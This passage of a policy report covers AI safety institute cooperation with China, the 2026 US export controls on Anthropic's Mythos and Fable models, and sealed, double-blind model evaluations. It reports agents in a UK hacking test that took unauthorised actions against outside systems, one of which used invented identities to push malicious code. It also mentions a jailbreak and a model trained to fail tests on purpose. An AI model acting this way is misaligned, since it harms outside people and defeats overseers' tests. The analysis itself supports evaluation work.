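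Congress has also been hostile to cooperation. In January 2025, for example, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban American companies from AI research in China or with Chinese companies. The network had already met by then, so the bill cannot explain China's original exclusion, but it shows the opposition an American official might face for proposing to admit China now.

### Letting China into some of the work

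Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a compromise with three levels of membership.

| Level | Who could join | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with established institutes | Vote, lead working groups and use everything the network shares |
| Associate | Countries with newer programmes, or ones that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups, see selected material and watch decisions being made |
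| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities and companies | Advise on particular projects and use selected material |

The network could admit China as an associate, or it could leave out the Chinese government and admit as observers individual scientists or bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or a research centre at Tsinghua University. Cooperation could start with a single short project, which the members would not have to repeat if it went badly.

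China develops some of the world's most capable models, and accidents with them could harm other countries. Partial membership would let its experts help write common tests without giving them everything the members share. Britain did something similar at Bletchley Park by inviting China to only some of the sessions.

The main security objection is that sensitive information could spread. Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that details of an advanced model could help a rival build its own, and that results from hacking tests may affect national security. Developers might also refuse to let an institute test their models if they knew the results would reach more governments.

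One proposed solution is to keep the most sensitive material, such as unreleased models and developers' technical secrets, out of the network altogether. The proposal applies even to the network's present members, some of whom may have weaker computer security than the American and British institutes. Allied institutes do not automatically get access to the strongest American models anyway. If the network adopted this proposal, a Chinese associate would have little to steal, though its staff could still pick up information in conversation.

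The members already limit what they tell each other and the public. In 2026 Canada's institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods but hold back details such as dangerous biological questions and new jailbreaks. The network could apply a similar rule to China, perhaps withholding more details.

Beijing might not accept a lower rank, however. A country that feared the embarrassment of rejection could also resent a seat without a vote, especially if Kenya and Singapore could vote. Admitting individual Chinese scientists as observers would avoid some of this problem, but they could not make promises on behalf of their government.

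China now also has a grouping separate from the network, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which was formed in Shanghai in July 2026. China has agreed to discuss AI with the United States directly rather than through a grouping.

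## Who was allowed to test the strongest American models in 2026?

Belonging to the network did not guarantee access to the strongest American models. In April 2026, Britain was the only foreign member that had received Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. In June, the US government cut off all foreigners from the model's successor for several weeks. In September, Anthropic released a newer version without letting the British institute test it first. Fear of China was part of the reason for the June order, but Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products in China, so the order mostly affected allies.

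### The request in Singapore

That spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank had pressed Anthropic's delegates to share Mythos at a closed track-two dialogue in Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was hosting the meeting. The delegates refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, which credits the New York Times.

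The news alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council. According to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. They may be right, but they spoke anonymously and, as far as is known, gave no proof.

China asked openly for access to Mythos, which is not spying. It also had a defensive reason to ask, since its officials feared that the United States would use the model against Chinese networks. But access would also have let Chinese experts study the best hacking model then known. Anthropic did not need a government order to refuse.

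### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

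According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

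Both grounds were open to challenge. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence was behind the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether he had skipped a public notice that the law requires.

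If querying a model counts as an export, a foreign institute could need a licence for joint testing, even if the tests are black-box. The order did not distinguish between testers from allied and rival states.

### Why did Washington act?

The best-documented explanation is a jailbreak. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, told the government that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws, and it identified weaknesses that an attacker could use. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a weakness. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the problem minor and refused to fix it.

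Anthropic argued that the problem did not justify the order. On the day the order arrived, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). It later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, a foreign intelligence service could get little from the jailbreak that it could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

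A second explanation is that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear which group this was, how it got in, or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

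In early June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to include SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, among other new members. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove the carrier over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relays a report by Wired. SK Telecom denied having such ties. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, though its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese interests. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos in the same expansion, so those interests alone do not explain why officials singled out the carrier.

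Reports differ on how much this affair contributed to the order. Tom's Hardware treats it as separate from the jailbreak dispute. The Washington Post, as cited in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, connects the two more closely. According to the Post, the government had approved 111 organisations when Anthropic announced it had added about 50 more. Anthropic then took several days to name them, and officials began to consider export controls.

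The jailbreak was probably the immediate trigger, since both sides describe an argument about it just before the order. The report of a China-linked group comes from a single unnamed source. Lutnick's letter mentions Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but the regulation he used requires a risk of that kind, so the wording does not show that anyone had obtained the model. Anthropic's statement does not settle the matter either, because it covers only certain conversations and officials may have had suspicions they did not share.

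The explanations are compatible, since officials who already feared that China could get access to Mythos through a partner would have taken a jailbreak of Fable more seriously. Some people also suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to allow more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

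| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Selected Glasswing members | The public |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved American institutions | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved American institutions, with talks about adding others | The public |

The first step made access depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. The approved institutions could give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees, and Anthropic could again give it to its own. A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model without a licence, while an engineer at a British company could not.

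Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters.

Foreign partners did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about whom to add. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A foreign institute planning a months-long test could not be sure its access would last.

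### What happened to foreign testers

The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the start of July, the European Commission still hoped to get the model through Glasswing. In the meantime, it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

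While the order was in force, the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met in France. Delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban. Most of these discussions were with Lutnick at the opening dinner. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could have been countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The meeting produced no agreement. Ten days later, Lutnick used the same phrase for the institutions on his list, all of which were American.

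The order also unsettled other governments' testing bodies. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked to receive relevant American information before Washington took similar action again. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) also reports that Kim saw a risk for countries outside the leading group if both the United States and China tightened their controls. This is one official's account of what the others thought, but the request he describes is modest, since it would not let the institutes block American action.

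Britain's institute kept better access than the others for most of the summer. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release and was testing Mythos 5 in July. But on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. The newspaper said that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

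Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The British government avoided criticising the company and said that the two still worked closely together, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). But on 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

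One possible reason, unrelated to espionage, is that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against outside people and systems during the institute's hacking tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

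Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The pause might explain why the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, but not why American testers did, unless Anthropic trusted their precautions more. The institute has since improved how it isolates and monitors tests, and on 23 October it published a study of why the model had behaved as it did (AISI, 2026).

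Another possibility is that Anthropic was following the government's wishes. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only selected American organisations could use it. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations after the June order, and the British institute tested it anyway. Nobody seems to have publicly accused the institute of leaking a model or spying on a developer.

### The American testing framework

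An executive order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models to the US government for 30 days of testing before general release. Chatham House reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days and that the administration shortened it after lobbying. The order also tells agencies to set up a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, with a deadline in August, and a clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

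The American government receives a covered model before any other "trusted partner". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that a classified threshold determines whether a model is covered. The secrecy benefits security, because rivals could learn from a published threshold which abilities Washington considers dangerous and how well it can measure them. But it also prevents allies from applying the same standard to their own models. Two states running a joint test would need to agree on what result should cause alarm, so American officials would have to disclose part of the threshold or write a separate one.

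RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Act publicly sets out the legal grounds on which its AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, so outsiders can see and debate those powers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September the Trump administration was still declining to publish its own security framework, and that groups from both the left and the right asked for its release.

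Anthropic has published its commitments under the arrangement. It promised designated agencies early access to the models, and their safeguards, when those models substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. Its staff will work alongside the government's testers, and it will supply computing power for the tests. It will also notify the government of serious jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.

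The promises on Anthropic's list do not cover the risk from insiders, because none of them concerns how the agencies will screen or monitor their testers. The unpublished framework may contain such rules, but the foreign governments that would have to rely on them in a joint test cannot see them.

Developers have reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement is. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, yet Lutnick restricted the model three days after launch. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release.

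### Does tight access make anyone safer?

Each new organisation with access gives a spy more people to recruit and more systems to attack. In April, hobbyists had reached Mythos Preview with help from a contractor's access, so officials had good reason to scrutinise the list of partners. The accident at the British institute shows that honest testers can also put outsiders in danger. RUSI accepts several of the arguments for restricting the strongest models, including the need to vet experts and control where they work.

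Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes does not prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI, and weakens the evidence and trusted relationships that governments would need to respond. Restrictions just before release also do not slow the development of new models, and Chatham House doubts that they can stop the technology from spreading for long.

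Britain's institute is also hard to replace. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said it had more overall capacity than CAISI. The Star describes CAISI as smaller and less well funded, with about $10 million for 2026. The British institute's earlier tests helped Anthropic improve its safeguards. The institute can still find weaknesses in a model it gets only after release, but by then attackers can look for them too.

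Tight access also means allies must trust American results that they cannot check. That is difficult when the government that tests the models also wants American companies to win the AI race and keeps its threshold secret. RUSI warns that countries outside the United States may turn to open-weight models instead, many of them Chinese. Fewer foreigners would then rely on the models that American testers protect.

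Security alone seems a weak reason to exclude the British institute from testing a model that more than 100 American institutions can use. It is a stronger reason when the model is unreleased or the test requires the weights, but the June order covered all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Washington has other reasons to control access. Axios describes the models as a new tool of American influence because the administration can offer or withhold them when it bargains with allies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expects more restrictions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thinks Britain would be "unserious" to base its AI strategy on its AI testing institute beyond the next two years. If he is right, better security at the testing institute will not be enough to restore its access.

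## Can a model be tested without exposing it or the tests?

In 2026 the American government and the developers controlled testing mainly by choosing whom to trust with a model. A sealed computer could reduce the need for that trust. It takes the model from the developer and the questions from the testers, runs the test, and releases only the result. In August 2026 Google and several partners tested one of its smaller models in roughly this way. But the partners were on good terms, and they relied on Google's cloud and on American chips, which a Chinese institute would have little reason to trust.

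### Two secrets and one result

The developer wants to hide its model's weights, and the testers want to hide their questions, because these may contain state secrets and the developer could use them to train the model to pass. An ordinary test protects only the weights or the questions. *TRUCE* (2024), a study of private benchmarks, describes the two usual options, in which either the testers send their questions to the developer's service or the developer gives the testers the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given outsiders the unprotected weights of a leading model just to keep a test secret.

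Both sides also have to trust the result. If the testers cannot see the model, they may suspect that the developer swapped in a weaker one. The developer may suspect that the questions were unfair if it cannot see them. A sealed test therefore has to produce evidence of which model and questions were used.

### The tools

A cryptographic commitment fixes a file's identity without revealing the file. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. The developer picks a secret random number $r$ and publishes

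$$c=H(r\,\|\,M)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $M$ is the file of weights, and $\|$ means joining the two end to end. The fingerprint $c$ does not reveal the weights, but if the developer later changes even one of them, the fingerprints will no longer match. The random number matters most for a short file, such as a list of questions. Without it, someone who guessed the wording could confirm the guess by hashing it.

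A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts whatever the program keeps in memory with a key it creates at the start and destroys at the end.

Remote attestation is a signed proof of which program an enclave is running. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the hashes. People elsewhere can then build the same program from its source code and compare its hashes with the signed ones, provided that the build produces an identical file every time.

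A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that the weights with fingerprint $c$ score 71 percent on a given set of questions. The testers could check the proof on their own computer without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads, because a detailed radiation measurement would reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed value, and shows only a green or a red light. The host country fears that the device might secretly record the data, while the inspectors fear a hidden switch that turns the light green. One way to reassure both is to build several identical devices from simple parts. The inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart, and the host keeps the one that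 measured the warhead.

An enclave does much the same job for an AI model, but it runs on chips with tens of billions of transistors, so taking a few of the chips apart would not prove much.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose a Chinese institute wants to test an unreleased American model with 200 secret multiple-choice questions about biological weapons. The two governments have agreed to learn only whether the model gets at least 120 right. The protocol below adapts Trask and colleagues' proposal. It also ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test, an idea from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

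1. The two sides agree on the number of questions, the threshold and the program that will run the test. Both can read the whole program.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and the institute publishes one to the questions and answer key. Each side sees only the other's fingerprint.
3. An operator starts the enclave. The program creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one secret. The chip signs a report with the program's fingerprint, the public key and a new random number from each side, so that nobody can reuse an old report. Both sides see the report.
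4. Each side builds the program itself, compares the fingerprints and checks the chip's signature. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
5. The developer sends the weights and the institute sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The operator sees the size of the files but not their contents. The program checks both files against the commitments and stops if either fails to match.
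6. The model answers the questions and the program marks the answers. Nobody outside sees the questions, the answers or the weights. The program always takes the same time, because a varying time could give something away.
7. The enclave releases a signed statement containing the fingerprints and the result. Both sides receive the same statement, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its keys.

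If $s_i$ is 1 when the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 when it does not, the result is

$$R=\begin{cases}\text{alarm} & \text{if } s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{200}\ \ge\ 120\\ \text{no alarm} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Neither side learns any single $s_i$, or even the total.

A dishonest developer could still try to use the result to learn about the questions, for example by training the model to fail on purpose if they mention a certain technique. A result with two possible values reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. An exact score from 0 to 200 could reveal up to $\log_2 201\approx 7.7$ bits. Testers could also piece together what the model knows by repeating the test with different questions, so the two sides would have to limit the number of runs.

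The developer also needs some assurance that the hidden questions are fair. The institute could commit to 400 questions, let the developer pick 200 at random to read, and use the other 200 for the test. If the institute planted 10 unfair questions, the chance of the developer seeing none of them would be less than 1 in 1,000. This would not work if all the questions were classified.

Agreeing on the program may be the hardest step, because the developer's code for running the model can be as secret as the weights. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer black out parts of the code. Software would then check that the hidden parts use only approved mathematical functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

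### What the pilots did

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on private data, ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's institute. They used GPT-2, a small, old model, in place of a private Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

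Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025 that tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, and they had to compress the model to fit. The compressed model generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from using ordinary processors. The compressed model scored 51 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 59 percent for the uncompressed one, so testing a compressed model may understate what the original can do.

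The August 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that supports enclaves. One set of questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, and had never been shown to any model. It covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. Google could not see the questions or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

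The MLCommons test differed from the seven-step protocol because AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, decrypted the model's answers and had its staff grade them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. Between rivals, giving the testers the answers would bring back the risk of copying and show them far more than whether the model passed.

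Trask and colleagues also admit several gaps. Google could not rewrite all its code with open-source parts in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. A Chinese institute would probably withhold its questions because of any one of these gaps.

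Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters on newer chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential computing slowed the model by about 1.5 percent on four chips and 3 percent on eight, although a badly configured system could lose 30 to 40 percent. They work for a company that specialises in this technology, and they measured speed but not security. Eight of these chips have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Larger models would need several linked machines, which they did not test.

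In March 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, agreed to work with OpenMined on tests that keep models or questions confidential, including for national security reasons (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Google's researchers think double-blind evaluations will be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and government testers (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

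### Could a proof replace the chip?

A zero-knowledge proof does not need a trusted chip, but it hides only the model. The developer has to run the model on the test questions to produce the proof, so the developer sees the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving a model's score, uses public test material.

The testers can still prevent cheating by committing to their questions first and revealing them only after the developer has committed to its weights. The developer then can't train the model on the questions without changing the fingerprint. This would suit a test whose questions are new but harmless, but not one whose questions contain military secrets.

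Cryptographic proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a check that takes milliseconds, but the proof includes some of the model's weights. By November 2026, two much faster proof systems had appeared, Anthropic's FlashProve and Sable, which Solberg describes and compares with its rivals in *Sable* (2026).

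| System | Largest model | Proving speed | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 33 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B | 122 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

FlashProve multiplies the computing work by 70 to 95, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). By default, each proof covers one token, which can follow up to about 1,000 tokens of text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is one letter. At 111 tokens a second, proving the answers to 200 questions of that length would take about half an hour on one H100. The hypothetical agent test of 2 billion tokens would take about 209 days, or two days on 100 chips. Those agent-test estimates are optimistic, because agents work with much longer texts than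 FlashProve has handled.

The proofs also apply to a slightly altered version of the model. Both systems use whole-number arithmetic because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg reports that this changed the top-ranked next token in about 14 percent of positions for one model in Sable, and in 7 to 9 percent for FlashProve. Even so, Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

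Other techniques could keep both the model and the tests secret without a special chip. With homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted data without decrypting it. With secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing on its own, and they calculate the result together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have applied both techniques to language models, but both add a lot of extra computation. For now, an enclave is the only practical way to keep both secrets when testing a large model.

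### Who has to trust the chip?

An enclave protects its users as long as the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire against them. A company renting computers from Google can reasonably assume they won't, but a Chinese institute would have to assume the same of an American developer and of chips from NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, all subject to American law. If the American government obtained a manufacturer's certification keys, it could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, and the institute would send it the test questions.

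Trask and colleagues point out that the lowest layer of software, which only the manufacturer can inspect, is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot alter it for one victim. This is reassuring about a dishonest operator, but less so about a government that can pressure the manufacturer.

Using chips from both countries would solve only half the problem. Schnabl and colleagues note that running a test on several makers' chips makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose that each of three makers' chips has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that all three give a false result is $0.1^3$, or 0.1 percent. But the chance that at least one of them leaks the model and the questions is

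$$1-0.9^3\approx 27\%$$

An American developer would be very unlikely to send an unreleased model to a Chinese chip on these terms. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so the method could work well for such a model if the test questions were not too sensitive.

The chips also have security flaws that neither government planted. Google's pilot used Intel's enclave technology, and the 2024 trial used AMD's. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a study of protected machines in data centres, cites attacks on both. Manufacturers can fix many flaws with updates, and testers can refuse to use machines that lack them. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's enclaves, warns that connecting a processor's enclave to a graphics chip's gives attackers more places to attack.

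*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a technical commentary from noze, notes that the H100's stated protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A state intelligence service could carry out such an attack, so it matters who houses the machine. A successful attack would expose the test questions if the developer houses it, or the model's weights if the testers do, and losing the weights is probably much worse.

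### Is the tested model the one in use?

A commitment proves that the model did not change after the developer committed to it, but not that the developer committed to the right model. A dishonest developer could prepare a weakened version, commit to that, and follow every later step honestly.

When a model is sold to the public, users can help check that it is the one that was tested. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer also serves the model from an enclave, and each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes a similar check with zero-knowledge proofs. With FlashProve, the developer also commits to a model and proves that each answer came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help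 verify that developers comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

These checks are of little use for a model that only the developer's staff use, because no outsider receives its answers. The developer could use a stronger model internally and never mention it. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the developer's computers and what runs on them, which would require much more intrusive access than the test.

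Even if the test uses the right weights, it may not show what the model can do in practice, because that also depends on the model's tools, instructions and computing time. The commitment could cover a fixed set of tools and instructions, but the developer could still use better ones internally. Each update to the model also changes the fingerprint, so the two sides would have to decide which updates require a new test.

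### Tests that people have to read

The 200-question test is easy to seal because a program can mark it. Many tests of dangerous abilities are harder to seal, since an expert may have to judge whether a recipe would work, and staff usually adjust their prompts and software after reading what went wrong, as they did with o1.

Mistakes in the marking would also be hard to notice if an enclave released only a score. In the joint test of Llama 3.1, the three institutes read the model's answers together to find out why their scores differed, which they could not have done with the scores alone.

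Testers can rehearse on a substitute, such as an open-weight model that gives answers in the same format. This helps them find faults in their software, but the real model may have different weaknesses. Another AI model inside the enclave could grade free-text answers, and the two sides could check beforehand how closely its grades match those of human experts on harmless examples. They would still have to accept its mistakes on the secret questions.

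Long agent runs, which can take thousands of steps, are even harder to evaluate. An agent may fail because it lacks the skill, because a tool broke, or because it found a way to cheat, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. UK AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. One compromise would be to let a few people from both sides read transcripts in a guarded room, but they would then learn some of the secrets that the enclave was meant to protect.

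A hacking test would also put a model that attacks computers inside the machine that protects the model's weights and the testers' questions. Trask and colleagues speculate that if the model tampered with its surroundings, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. That would require repeated checks during the test, because the signed report that Asad and Grunseid describe covers only the software loaded at the start. Running the simulated network on a separate machine would be safer, but that machine's operator could then see the model's commands.

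### What a single score gives away

An enclave can hide the weights, the questions and every answer, but the result still tells a rival something about the model. Take the rival that thinks it equally likely that an unreleased model completes a certain attack 60 percent of the time or only 10 percent. The enclave runs the attack ten times and reports only that the model succeeded at least four times. The chance of this is 94.5 percent for the stronger model and 1.3 percent for the weaker one, so the odds that the model is the stronger one become

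$$\frac{0.945}{0.0128}\approx 74\ \text{to}\ 1$$

The exact count of six successes would have given odds of about 1,800 to 1. Hiding the count weakens the evidence, but odds of 74 to 1 would still convince most governments. The enclave would keep the rival from learning how the attack worked or how to defeat the model's safeguards, which are the details most useful to a hacker, but it would do much less to prevent capability mapping.

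The two sides can reduce this leak by setting a threshold that they expect the model not to cross. The rival would then learn little from a "no alarm" result, because it already expected one. It would learn something important only if the model crossed the threshold, which is also when the rival would most need the warning.

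## Could a neutral country or body host the tests?

A neutral host is a third state or independent body that holds the model or runs the test for two rivals. Nobody appears to have offered to do this for the United States and China, but researchers have designed a data centre that could be used this way, and Singapore has done some of the work on a smaller scale. A host could keep Chinese testers away from an American model and American engineers away from the Chinese test questions. However, both governments would have to trust the host, and both would have a reason to spy on it.

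### Four jobs a host could do

| Job | What the developer must trust the host with | What the testers must trust the host with |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model | The weights | Making sure that the copy is the right one |
| Holding the questions | Rejecting unfair questions | The questions and the answer key |
| Running the test | The model's answers, and the weights if the model runs on the host's machines | The questions, and an honest record of the answers |
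| Certifying the result | Revealing only what both sides agreed | Noticing if the developer rigs the test |

Holding the model's weights is the riskiest job for a host. In an ordinary test the weights stay on the developer's servers, so sending a copy abroad gives thieves a second place to attack. Trask and colleagues write that many outside evaluators receive weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as those examining a model's internal signals, but most struggle to get copies of the leading models. A host serving a rival government would probably find it even harder to get them.

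The developer could send the host an encrypted copy and split the key. It picks a random string $K_1$ as long as the key $K$ and computes

$$K_2=K\oplus K_1$$

where $\oplus$ compares the two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The developer keeps $K_1$ and the host keeps $K_2$. Each half looks random on its own, but $K_1\oplus K_2$ gives back $K$. A thief who robbed the host would therefore get nothing usable. This protects the model only in storage, because the host's machine has to decrypt the weights to run them. During the test the host would still need a secure enclave or a very well-guarded room.

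A simpler option is to leave the model with its developer and use the host as a go-between. The host collects questions from several governments, sends them to the developer's service, marks the answers and gives each government only its scores. The testers never see the answers, so they cannot use them to train a copy. The developer sees the questions but cannot be sure which government wrote them, though it might guess from the subject. This would work for questions that are merely unpublished, but not for questions that contain military secrets.

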